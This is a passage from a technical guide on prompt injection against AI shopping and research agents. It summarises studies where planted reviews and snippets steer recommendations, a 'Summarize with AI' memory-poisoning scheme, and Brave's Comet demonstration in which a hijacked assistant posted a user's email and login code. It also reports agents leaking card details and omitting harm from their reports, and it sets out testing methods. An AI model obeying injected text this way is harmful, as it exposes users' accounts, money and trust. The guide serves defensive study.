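where "returned" means that the altered page reached the agent.

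| Agent | Altered page returned | Product named, if returned | Product named, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

In one run, the agent looked for Mexican restaurants in Austin. A single sentence added to a Reddit snippet promoted a restaurant that doesn't exist, and the agent's report listed it among real ones as "highly recommended", with a link to the thread.

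These figures depend on two assumptions that favour the attacker. The researchers picked each page from the agent's own search records, and they assumed the search engine would show the added words in its snippet, although it could choose any sentence from a long thread. The second assumption matters less than it seems. When the researchers added about 130 words to the end of whole Reddit threads, on up to three pages per topic, the reports still named the product in 30% to 53% of the runs in which the agent retrieved an altered page.

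All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap model, so newer agents may do better. Exposure also varies a lot between products. Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from user-written sites, while OpenAI's equivalent cited such sites only three times in 176 reports. But citations don't show everything an agent read, and they are a poor guide to how much a page influenced the answer. Co-STORM cited the altered page every time its search returned it, but named the invented product in only about half of those runs.

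### Old tricks on newer models

Researchers and journalists demonstrated this kind of steering in 2024. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) asked Microsoft's Bing to choose between an invented camera and cameras from Nikon or Fujifilm. After their attack, Bing recommended the invented camera slightly more often than the real ones. They also found that competitors have a reason to respond with their own attacks, although all the products lose visibility as the attacks spread.

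In December 2024, the Guardian tested ChatGPT's search feature on a fake page of camera reviews. According to heise's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*, hidden text asking for a purely positive assessment overrode the negative reviews on the page. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions* adds that hidden text could sway the answer even without instructions.

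Some assistants now recognise a crude command. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a June 2026 test that used a review page for non-existent earbuds. A hidden line told AI assistants to praise the earbuds and add a tag to the answer. The visible text claimed, without evidence, that the battery stops holding a charge after about three months. Each assistant received its own copy of the page, so the server log recorded which ones had opened it.

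Nine of the twelve assistants opened the page. Mistral obeyed the hidden line and included the tag. Claude, Grok and Kimi refused and warned the user about the page, and the other five didn't obey. But all eight assistants that answered from the page repeated the battery claim, four of them as plain fact.

The test used one easy command and ran eleven of the assistants only once each, so the result isn't a success rate. ChatGPT was one of three assistants that never opened the page, so the test can't show whether the Guardian's trick would still work on ChatGPT.

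Commands also still work on some recent models. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) adapted the 2024 commands from Nestaas and colleagues and put them on pages of travel reviews where the attacker had written a quarter of the reviews. Four models from 2025 and 2026 recommended the attacker's invented company in 66.0% of cases.

Planted reviews with no command worked almost as well when they falsely accused the real companies of a safety hazard. The same models then chose the attacker's company in 60.4% of cases. They did so in only 8.2% when the accusation was unethical conduct, so they weren't simply believing every complaint. In a separate trial on a live page, Microsoft's Edge browser with Copilot chose the attacker's company in all 20 runs with the false hazard claim and in four of 20 with the command.

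### How far one page can move a recommendation

In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) measured how often a model recommends a product that doesn't exist. They saved ten search results for each of 225 product searches. In selected pages, they replaced the most prominent real brand with an invented one and left everything else unchanged, including the page's address and its position in the results.

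One altered page at the top of the results led the models to recommend the invented product in 2% to 27% of cases, depending on the model. When the altered page was lower in the results, the rate was 1% to 4%. When the researchers altered the top three pages, the rate ranged from 13.3% to 73.8% across twelve models.

The 27% figure has a narrower basis than the others because the single-page tests covered only six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and 45 digital products, so 27% is 12 products. In the three-page test, digital products were among the least affected, with average rates of 23% to 31%, compared with 82% for restaurants. A single page might therefore do more damage to a restaurant search. Luo and Chen found that models resisted better in categories where they already agreed on which real brands to recommend.

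Swapping the brand name turns praise for a real product into praise for the fake one, so the real product also loses support. A stranger who posts a comment can't make that swap. When the researchers instead added a promotional paragraph and kept the rest of the page, the attack was weaker on average.

The top search result is also the easiest for outsiders to write to. In these Chinese-language searches, at least 52% of first results were forums, blogs and similar pages where any account holder can post, compared with 23% of all results. A smaller repeat in English gave rates within ten percentage points of the original rates for eight of the twelve models.

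*One Polluted Page Is Enough* compares fake products with real ones but doesn't compare claims with commands. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) made that second comparison in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked each model for ranked lists of restaurants, hotels and tour operators, saved the pages it found, altered one, and gave the set back to the model in the same order. Any consistent change in the ranking therefore came from the altered page.

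The attack was adaptive, with up to 20 attempts per trial. The chosen business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, but only 12 of those successes came on the first attempt. It never came first in 160 runs with unaltered pages.

To compare types of text, Caville and colleagues scored how far the business rose:

G = (ρ₀ − ρ*) / (L − 1), limited to the range from −1 to 1

Here L is the length of the list, ρ₀ is the original position, and ρ* is the best position reached. A business missing from the list counts as position L + 1. A score of 1 means the business rose to first place from the bottom of the list or from outside it.

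| Where the added text was | Average score for claims | Average score for commands |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text | 0.958 | 0.208 |
| Link and image descriptions | 0.562 | 0.146 |
| Link and image descriptions, encoded | 0.500 | 0.375 |

Claims did better in all three rows, but the last row is based on only 4 trials with claims and 8 with commands. The difference for visible text is more convincing because it is large and appears with both models. For Sonnet 5, the scores were 0.917 for claims and 0.042 for commands, and the model sometimes identified the command as an embedded instruction and named the page it came from. The claims were false, and the researchers didn't test whether honest ones would work as well. They also didn't test other companies' models.

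One of their examples shows how a model can drop the source of a claim. When the business was in second place, Sonnet 5 used the words "claiming to be" to attribute an invented statistic to the business. When the business reached first place, the model stated the statistic as fact.

### When the instruction is already in memory

A page can also affect answers long after the user has closed it. Some company blogs have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Because the request arrives as the user's own message, the assistant may save it as a preference. The saved note then enters the context of later conversations, including ones in which the assistant reads no hostile page.

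Microsoft (2026) examined 60 days of links sent by email and found over 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. Free tools for making such buttons are available. Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't report how many people clicked or how often an assistant saved the note. It says results varied between assistants and over time. It warns that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust comments strangers have posted there.

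Most assistants let users view and delete saved information. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, but the explanation may be wrong. In the twelve-assistant test, Perplexity said it couldn't retrieve a page that the server log shows it had opened twice.

### Three checks on one answer

Suppose a research agent recommends Kettle B because "owners widely report that it is the quietest", and cites four pages. The kettle and all the figures for it below are invented. To check the recommendation, the developer should save the text of each page as the model received it and turn memory off so that an old note can't affect the result. Reading the report for oddities probably won't help, since the Austin report read like any other restaurant guide.

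The quickest check is to compare the claim with the cited text.

| Cited page | What it says about Kettle B's noise | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forum thread | One commenter calls it nearly silent | One source, anonymous |
| Comparison blog | Repeats the comment and links to the thread | Same source as the thread |
| Seller's listing | Calls it very quiet | The seller's own claim |
| Consumer magazine | Gives measurements for six other kettles | None |

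No page says that owners widely report anything. Luo and Chen saw models invent this kind of support, including claims that technical communities often recommended a fake brand of screen protector. Comparing the answer with its source pages exposes such additions, but not a lie that the agent accurately repeated from a page.

The next check is to count independent sources. A source is independent if its writer has first-hand knowledge, has no stake in the product, and isn't repeating another source on the list. By this standard, the four citations amount to one anonymous comment. The number of reviews on a page can mislead in the same way. In one test by Zendel and colleagues, four planted reviews on a page of 120 worked about as well as 32.

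An agent can do some of this counting itself. Zendel and colleagues told three models to find independent support before rejecting a company on safety grounds. The attack's success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6%, although the models still mentioned the false hazard in nearly every answer. The researchers didn't test an attacker who spreads the same lie across several sites. The rule would also delay a true warning from a single customer.

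A broader instruction can backfire. When Luo and Chen told models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and look for agreement between sources, recommendations of the fake product rose by 10.5 percentage points on average. They also tried automatically removing any brand that appeared in fewer than four of the ten pages. This caught the fake in 90% of cases but also removed 52% to 73% of legitimate recommendations. Appearing in only a few pages is therefore a reason to investigate a product rather than remove it automatically.

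The last check is to remove one page and rerun the agent on the rest. Let p(S) be the share of runs that recommend Kettle B when the agent has the full set of pages, S. The influence of page i is

Δᵢ = p(S) − p(S without i)

The developer runs each version ten times, because a model's output can change even when its input doesn't. The developer then compares the recommendations rather than the wording. In one case that Caville and colleagues studied, 20 runs on the same pages produced 16 different texts, but the business they were tracking never changed position.

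| Pages given to the agent | Runs recommending Kettle B | Influence of the missing pages |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 9 of 10 | – |
| Without the magazine | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Without the blog | 8 of 10 | 0.1 |
| Without the thread | 5 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Without the thread and the blog | 1 of 10 | 0.8 |

With so few runs, the fall from nine to five could be chance, but the fall to one is very unlikely to be. Removing only the thread leaves its comment in the blog, so pages that share an origin have to be removed together. Otherwise, an attacker who planted the same claim on two pages could make each page look harmless.

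The agent must also work from the saved pages, since a new search could return different ones. If the agent searches in several rounds, however, the removed page may already have influenced later queries. The developer can then block the page from the start and repeat the whole search, but some of the difference in the answer may come from the new results.

A high Δ shows that the recommendation depends on a page, not that the page is false. A careful laboratory test could justifiably have as much influence as the forum comment. Here, the recommendation depends on one anonymous remark, so the report should attribute the claim to a single forum user and base its advice on the kettles that the magazine measured.

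## Comparing agent designs by what a hijacked agent could reach

The forum comment behind the Kettle B recommendation could at worst mislead the user. An agent that can also open the user's email or pay for a kettle could do far more damage after reading the same comment. Anyone choosing between agents needs to know what each one could reach if it followed instructions planted in third-party text.

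An agent's reach is also easier to determine than how often it follows injected instructions. In StakeBench, the attack success rate depended on the combination of agent and model, and it may change whenever a company updates either one. A developer can determine reach by listing the agent's tools, accounts and permissions, without running any attacks. Ranking designs by reach follows David C's advice to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the agent.

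### Five questions about each product

The answers apply only to one configuration of a product, because the same assistant may run with memory on or off and with the user signed in or out.

1. What outsiders' text does it read? The inventory of pages and fields answers this. An agent that opens outside websites is exposed to many more writers than one that reads a single shop's reviews.
2. What private data can it reach? Data the agent can open counts as much as data already in its context. A browser agent may start a task knowing only the request and still be one step away from the user's inbox.
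3. What can it change or send? Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that any web request can carry stolen data, even one that only loads an image. An agent that merely reads pages can still leak data if it chooses which addresses to open.
4. Does it remember anything afterwards? Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, warn that the web agent MultiOn could keep a card number in its memory long after a purchase, where the user couldn't see it.
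5. Does it work unattended? A request for approval protects the user only if ordinary software enforces it. If the model is supposed to ask, a hijacked model can skip the question.

The questions about actions and approval are easier to answer if you imagine that the attacker has written the model's next output. The attacker can then reach any action the software would carry out without stopping for approval. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains that a valid credential can give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the user has authorised.

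### Why the combination matters

Suppose a review contains an instruction to post the user's address. An agent can leak the address this way only if it reads text from people the developer doesn't trust, has access to the address, and can send information out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft, no matter how readily the model follows injected instructions.

Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". He recommends that people who connect their own tools avoid it entirely, because he doubts that filters can make it safe. Some vendors claim to stop 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If each hostile review independently had a 5% chance of passing the filter, an attacker who posted 20 would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through.

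Willison's version covers data theft but not an agent that buys the wrong kettle with a saved card, since no data leaves the user's control. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which draws on Willison's idea, is broader. It names three properties: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change something or communicate externally. An agent may have at most two of them in one session. If it needs all three, it must have human supervision or another reliable check.

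Two of Meta's examples resemble shopping agents. A travel assistant reads the web and has the user's private details, so a person must confirm each reservation or payment. A research assistant browses freely and fills in forms, so it runs in a browser without the user's logins.

Meta says the rule doesn't address misinformation in an agent's answers, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. An agent could follow the rule and still recommend the candle with the invented rating. Memory creates another gap because the rule applies to a session, which ends when the agent restarts with an empty context. A saved note, like those the "Summarize with AI" buttons request, carries over into the next session.

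### Five designs in order

The table ranks five designs in typical configurations, first by how many of Meta's three properties each one has, including any held back only by an approval step. Among designs with the same number, those that can do more harm without approval rank higher. The entries are judgements, and a developer should replace them with facts about the actual product.

| Rank | Design | Outsiders' text it reads | Private data within reach | What it can change or send | Memory | Unattended work | Properties |
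|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (greatest reach) | Browser agent in a logged-in session | Any page it opens | Every account open in the browser | Nearly anything the user could do there | Often | Many steps at a time | 3 |
| 2 | Retailer's own assistant, customer signed in | Listings and reviews; sometimes outside pages | The customer's orders and address; perhaps the shop's systems | The basket; sometimes orders and returns | Account history | Between the customer's messages | 3 |
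| 3 | Catalogue agent, buyer signed in | Sellers' text and numbers | Saved addresses and cards | The basket; payment after approval | Depends on the assistant | Up to the payment | 3, one behind approval |
| 4 | Search assistant, memory off | Any page it finds | Only what the user typed | Its answer; web requests | No | During the search | 2 |
| 5 | Review summariser without tools | Reviews | None | Its summary | No | Yes | 1 |

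The summariser ranks last, even though it reads the most exposed field on the page and runs unsupervised, because it has no tools or private data. A hijacked summariser can only write a bad summary. That can still matter because a shop may show the same summary to every visitor. If the shop also displays links from the summary, a hostile review could put an attacker's link on the product page.

The search assistant's ranking depends heavily on its memory setting. With memory on, it holds private data that it can send out in a web request without approval. It would then have all three properties and rank above the catalogue agent, whose payments require approval.

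The browser agent ranks first because its reach extends beyond shopping. A retailer's assistant ranks above the catalogue agent because it may change orders without a separate payment step and runs on the retailer's own systems, where a fault could affect other customers. A shop assistant that only answers product questions for signed-out customers belongs near the bottom.

### A forum comment and a logged-in browser

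The browser maker Brave tested Comet, Perplexity's rival browser, in July 2025. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a demonstration in which a user opened a Reddit thread and asked Comet's assistant to summarise it. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks it. The assistant obtained the user's email address from their Perplexity account and a one-time login code from their open Gmail account. It then posted both in a reply to the comment, which gave the attacker enough to take over the Perplexity account.

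The user did nothing after asking for the summary. Browsers normally stop one website from reading a user's data on another, but this protection didn't help because the assistant was acting as the user. Summarizing a Reddit thread doesn't require access to a mailbox or the ability to post, and removing either one would have stopped the attack in this form.

The only source here for Perplexity's response is Brave, a competitor. Brave reported the problem on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity acknowledged it and released an initial fix two days later. Brave found that fix incomplete. By 13 August the problem appeared to be solved, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. Brave later added that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack, and said it had reported the problem again. Brave's post describes a demonstration but gives no success rate, so we can't tell from it how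 often Comet obeyed such comments then or whether it would do so now.

A later account from Brave's side, *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, cites several further disclosures as evidence that Comet wasn't an isolated case. It also claims that OpenAI adopted some of Brave's recommendations in its Atlas browser.

Li and colleagues measured attack success rates against an early version of Anthropic's Computer Use agent. They invented a refrigerator brand, built a website for it and wrote Reddit posts that sent agents there. The invented brand let the posts appear in search results without catching real shoppers. The agent gave the site the user's card number and address in 10 of 10 trials when it started from one of these posts, and in none of 10 when the researchers gave it the link to the site directly.

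With ten trials each, the higher true rate could be as low as 74% and the lower one as high as 26%, so the gap is not due to chance. Li and colleagues attribute it to the agent's trust in established platforms. But the Reddit post also told the agent that the user's request had to be completed on the other site, and the agent didn't get that instruction when it received only the link. The test can't separate the effect of the instruction from trust in Reddit. All ten trials used the same post and began after the agent had found it, so the result doesn't measure how often the attack would succeed per shopping trip.

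In other trials, the agent downloaded and ran an unknown file, and emailed the user's parent to ask for money or card details. Each attack worked 10 times out of 10. The agent could give away the card number and email login only because the researchers had put them in its instructions, as a user might do to save time.

Li and colleagues recommend a list of approved sites, with the user's consent required for any new one. That would have stopped their own attack, which led to an unfamiliar site. It would not have stopped the leak in Brave's demonstration if the user had approved Reddit, Gmail and Perplexity, because the assistant visited no other sites.

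These agents date from 2025, and newer models may resist such simple instructions, but researchers still find agents they can hijack. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes attacks from July 2026 and traces the danger to giving a model email, a calendar, memory and the power to act.

### A retailer's assistant

The clearest public account of a vulnerable retail assistant comes from the vendor Rein Security, which says it found five linked weaknesses in an unnamed major retailer's shopping assistant. Nobody has confirmed the findings independently. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports that the product comparison feature fetched content from outside websites, so an attacker's page could enter the assistant's context.

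Rein Security claims that it then extracted the assistant's internal instructions and a description of its tools, and finally ran its own code in the system behind the assistant. If this is true, the hijacked assistant could do far more than compare products. The company says it looked at no user data outside its own test session and changed no production systems, so its report doesn't show that an attacker could have read other customers' orders.

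It also doesn't show that a hostile review alone could have done this. The researchers worked through the retailer's app and identified its search field as the main way in, so at least part of the attack came from the person using the app. The first stage, in which the assistant fetched a stranger's page, is the one that resembles a hostile review.

Rein Security told the retailer about the weaknesses on 13 March 2026 and says they were still there when it published its report on 16 July. It argues that retailers should monitor what an agent does internally as well as the messages going in and out, a conclusion that favors its own business. The lesson for ranking agent designs doesn't depend on the disputed parts. An assistant that seems to read only one shop's pages may also read the open web, and the chat window may not show what its tools can reach.

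### Whether catalogues are safer than pages

An agent can avoid web pages by requesting product records from a catalogue. On 13 October 2026, Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, opened a connection called Shop MCP to any compatible assistant. MCP, or Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Infobae's *Shopify permite que cualquier asistente de IA compre dentro de su catálogo* (2026) reports that the connection has 17 tools for searching more than a billion products and managing the basket and payment.

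An agent acting for a signed-in buyer can make purchases using the buyer's saved cards and addresses. By default, the buyer must confirm each purchase, but they can instead set a weekly, monthly or total budget within which the agent pays without confirmation. The budget limits the loss but removes the approval that kept this design in third place.

In August, the documentation for Shopify's *Shop MCP* listed one tool, which could only search. The service later let agents make payments as well as read, but its name stayed the same, so a developer has to repeat the ranking whenever a connected service adds tools.

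The catalogue removes some dangerous material. The sample product record in Shopify's *Global Catalog MCP* has a rating and a review count but no review text, so a command written in a review wouldn't reach the agent through that record. The agent also receives no pop-ups and no web page where it could mistake a review for a button. But named fields don't rule out forgery, as the agent data injection tests on emails and calendar entries showed.

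The record still includes text written by sellers, in the title, description, tags, image descriptions and shop name, and the description can contain HTML. Shopify's AI fills in some other fields, which can include a product's key features and a short sales pitch. Shopify's *About Catalogs* warns that the accuracy of the AI-filled fields varies, and Shopify tells sellers that their titles, descriptions and pictures influence the key features and sales pitch. A seller's exaggeration could therefore reach the agent in a field that looks like Shopify's judgement.

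Review counts and ratings can also be wrong without an attack. For a test in Search Engine Journal, Manić searched the catalogue for water bottles and gave the same 20 results to three Claude models, 50 times each. The results listed one bottle, from the brand nobl, with 5.0 stars from 447,221 reviews, about 68 times the 6,537 reviews shown on its page in the shop. The catalogue's record for one colour of the bottle listed 1,674 reviews, with an average of 4.2 stars.

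| Model | Picks of the nobl bottle | What its reasons mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45 of 50 | The figure of 447,221, every time |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39 of 50 | The figure of 447,221, in 33 picks |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 50 | A different bottle as the safe default |

Manić doesn't know what the larger number counts. It rose by six later the same day, so it is evidently a live total. The catalogue groups offers of the same product from several shops, which might inflate the count, and nothing in his account suggests that the seller falsified it. The test can't show how many of the 84 picks depended on the number of reviews, because none of his runs used the smaller figure and the bottle also had a perfect rating and a reasonable price. The models had no way to check the larger number.

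Under a trial scheme in the United States, the catalogue's results can also include the commission that a sale would earn the agent's developer, next to the price and rating. The commission is 1.5% in Shopify's example and has nothing to do with the buyer's interests. A later article in Search Engine Journal (2026) describes the scheme but doesn't test whether showing the commission changes what models choose.

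The evidence supports using a catalogue to keep out reviewers' commands and forged page structure. There is little reason to expect a catalogue to protect better against false facts, since the fake bargains in Manić's Christmas test came in Shopify's own listing format.

An assistant also keeps its other powers when it is connected to a catalogue. Willison's main worry about MCP is that it encourages people to combine tools from different sources. If a user adds Shop MCP to an assistant that already reads their email and opens web pages, a seller's description enters the same context as the email, and the whole assistant belongs at the top of the table.

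The same applies to agents that use a shop's structured tools inside the user's browser. Shopify's *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026) distinguishes these agents from ones that contact Shopify's servers directly. The page gives the agent a set of defined actions, so it doesn't have to search for buttons, but the agent still works in a browser where the user may be logged in to other accounts.

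At checkout, these tools let the agent change the contact details, delivery address and discount codes and select a saved card, according to Search Engine Journal's *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*. They don't let it change the items or enter a new card. Shopify tells agents to show the buyer the order and total and get permission before placing it. If the agent itself has to ask, a hijacked agent could skip that step, although some payments also require the buyer to log in or pass a security check. A buyer who sees the order should check the address as well as the price, since redirecting a parcel was one of the attacks that worked in StakeBench.

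## Testing an agent against injected content

An agent's permissions can show that, while shopping for a kettle, it could send a parcel to the wrong address, but not how often it would do so after reading a hostile review. To measure that, a developer needs a test shop, a set of ordinary shopping tasks, and enough runs to distinguish a real effect from chance.

### Setting up the test

The shop should be a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent's orders and messages can't reach anyone outside. A hostile review posted on a live shop could also mislead other people's agents. For their adaptive tests on BrowseSafe++ pages, Chen and colleagues give each case a sandbox with the pages, tools, files and messages the task requires, plus invented private data. They reset it to the same starting point before every attempt. Without the reset, a full basket or a saved note from one run could influence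 the next.

The test agent should match the one that customers will use, including its page format, memory setting and approval steps. User tasks should resemble real requests, including vague ones, because wording strongly affected results in earlier shopping tests. The table shows one complete case.

| Part of the case | Example |
|---|---|
| User's request | Buy a kettle under $40 with good reviews |
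| Attacked page | A kettle's page on which one review asks AI agents to change the delivery address |
| Clean copy | The same page without that review |
| Attacker's goal | An order whose address differs from the customer's saved address |
| Where to check the attack | The shop's order records, then the agent's final message |
| User's task completed if | The records show one suitable kettle, under $40, going to the saved address |

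The clean copy keeps the developer from blaming the injected text for something the agent does anyway, such as the unsafe actions that SeeAct took about equally often with and without an injection. If the attacker's goal is to sell a rival kettle, the developer can add a third copy in which an honest customer recommends the rival. This helps to show whether the agent is obeying the injected text or just trusting a review as it ordinarily would.

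The developer should write down the attacker's goal before the first run. Agents do many odd things, and if the goal isn't fixed in advance, someone reading the logs can count almost any of these as a successful attack.

The developer has to check the order records because the agent may leave the harm out of its report, as Kankaala's agent usually did after filling in the phishing form. A slanted recommendation doesn't show up in those records, so the developer also has to check the agent's answer.

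Suppose the developer writes 40 cases with various goals and runs each one five times on each copy. The results below are invented.

| | Clean copy | Attacked copy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 200 | 200 |
| Injected text entered the context | – | 160 |
| Attacker's goal met | 2 | 26 |
| User's task completed | 168 | 150 |

The attack success rate is 13%, and about one percentage point of that would have happened without an attack. If all 26 successes came from runs where the agent received the injected text, the rate among those runs is 16%. Task completion falls from 84% to 75%.

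A single combined score would hide the difference between an agent that resists attacks and one that abandons every purchase, which has an attack success rate of 0% but never buys anything. The developer should also keep both labels for each run, because the number of the 26 hijacked runs that ended in a normal-looking order can't be calculated from the totals.

Two earlier benchmarks, AgentDojo (2024) and WASP (2025), also score what an agent does under attack. Researchers wrote the injections for those benchmarks, whereas most of the injections in BrowseSafe++ come from live pages.

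### What a clean result can rule out

The 3/n limit for a sample of clean reviews also applies to an agent that resists the attack in all of n independent runs. It approximates the highest true success rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With n = 300, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, so 300 runs without a successful attack are still consistent with a true success rate of about 1%. That may be too high for a widely used agent. According to PYMNTS's *The Web Is Gaslighting AI Agents and Nobody Can Tell*, Anthropic regards a 1% success rate as a significant risk for large businesses.

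Comparing two versions of an agent takes even more runs. If one has a true rate of 2% and the other 1%, the developer needs about 2,300 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

These calculations assume the runs are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten hostile reviews tested 30 times each. If the agent treats a given review the same way every time, the developer has only ten independent results, and the upper limit is 26% instead of 1%. New reviews, products and requests therefore add more information than further repeats, although a few repeats are still needed to see how much the agent's behaviour varies.

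Even with a larger sample, the limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and an attacker can write a different kind.

### Why fixed texts mislead

To measure how much this matters, Chen and colleagues ran 1,024 tasks from BrowseSafe++ with each of seven models. They first used the injected text exactly as it had appeared on a live page or in the older synthetic collection. If the attack failed, software revised the text in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in all. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the attack succeeded, rounded to one decimal place.

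| Model | Original text | After revision | Revised, answer goals | Revised, state-changing goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0 | 93.6 | 98.0 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

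The original texts succeeded on only 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, and the resulting ranking of models would mislead a developer choosing between them. Kimi K2 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 5 when the researchers replayed the original texts, but it was the most vulnerable of the seven models once the attack could adapt.

Nasr and colleagues had already shown in 2025 that resistance to fixed texts doesn't imply resistance to an attacker who adapts, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Zou likewise argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that static benchmarks create a false sense of security.

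Scores on a known attack also become outdated as developers train against it. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes an automated tester that OpenAI uses to find weaknesses in its models. An early version discovered a method that fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI has since used the tester's attacks in training, and the same method now works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show how the newer model would handle a method nobody has found yet.

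An answer goal requires only that the agent tell the user something the attacker wants, such as which kettle to buy. A state-changing goal requires an action, such as placing an order or sending a message. Every model resisted state-changing goals better, and the gap was widest for the two most resistant models. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 40.57% of the answer goals and 7.90% of the state-changing ones.

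Some of the gap could come from agents trying and failing to carry out the attacker's action. That is unlikely to be the main reason, because Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 had much lower rates than models that are no more capable. These two models may have learned to be careful specifically about actions.

The overall rate depends on the mix of goals. The published percentages are consistent with 700 answer goals and 291 state-changing ones, with 33 tasks that may combine the two. Sonnet 5's overall rate would therefore have been much lower on a test made up mostly of purchases, and higher on a test of research agents. A developer should report rates for the two kinds of goal separately.

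An attacker can make 64 attempts by opening an account with the same shopping agent, practising in private, and posting only the version that worked. Editing a live review 63 times wouldn't work, because the attacker can't watch a stranger's agent read it. OpenAI's tester similarly practised in a simulation before attacking a real vending machine that an AI system runs in the company's office. It met all three of its goals: cutting the price of one item to $0.50, listing an expensive new item at the same price, and cancelling another customer's order. Help Net Security doesn't specify whether the machine received the attack as a customer's message or in something it read, so the result isn't evidence about reviews.

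The adaptive rates still don't predict how often one posted review would succeed. Each successful text was made for one page, one request and one model, whereas a real review has to work across different shoppers' requests. The search also stopped at the first success, and the same text might fail on the next run. To estimate the risk to shoppers, a developer can rerun each successful text many times with other requests.

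The models' weak points overlap. In 284 of the 1,024 tasks (27.73%), the attack eventually succeeded against all seven models. The researchers revised the text separately for each model, so this doesn't show that one text would work on all of them, but some tasks are evidently hard for any current agent to carry out safely.

### From one attempt to many

As with the 20 hostile reviews sent past a filter, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, each with a chance p of working, is

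P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A 2% chance per attempt becomes 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, over 50 attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent, though, and the true figure can be higher or lower than the formula gives. An attacker who learns from each failure does better on later attempts. But the figure can be lower when success rates vary widely between tasks. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance per attempt on one task in ten and no chance on the others. The average is still 2%, but after 50 attempts the attacker has succeeded on almost exactly 10% of tasks, not the 64% the formula gives.

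The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The actual rate rose more slowly, probably because nearly every attack fails in some scenarios.

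In Chen and colleagues' test, 64 independent attempts at the original texts' success rates would have broken Claude Sonnet 5 on 73% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 27%. The actual figures were 31% for Sonnet 5 and 65% for GPT-5.5. The original texts rarely worked against GPT-5.5, but revised versions often did. Sonnet 5 apparently resisted every version on most tasks. A developer therefore can't calculate the success rate for many attempts from the rate for one, and has to measure both.

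Results are also not independent across users. If thousands of people use the same agent and it reads the same review, they will tend to get the same result, so a developer may see no incidents for months and then many in a day. Changing models offers only partial protection. Zou estimates that 15% to 50% of attacks that work on one model also work on another.

A model with a very low failure rate per attempt can still fail many times. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 0.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in Gray Swan's public competition. In that competition, 464 people made over 272,000 attacks on 13 models, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026). If the attacks were divided evenly among the models, about 100 of those on Opus 4.5 succeeded.

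### Reading developers' own figures

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The results below are for recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Several come from press reports. "Not given" means the press report omits the detail, though the company's full document may include it.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Added safeguards | Attack success | Who ran the test |
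|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, tool use and screen control | 1; up to 15 | Apparently off | 0.2%; 2.0% | Gray Swan's benchmark, published by Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not given | Off; on | 3.70%; 0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding, tool use and screen control | Up to 15 | Apparently off | 20.0% | Gray Swan's benchmark, published by Anthropic |
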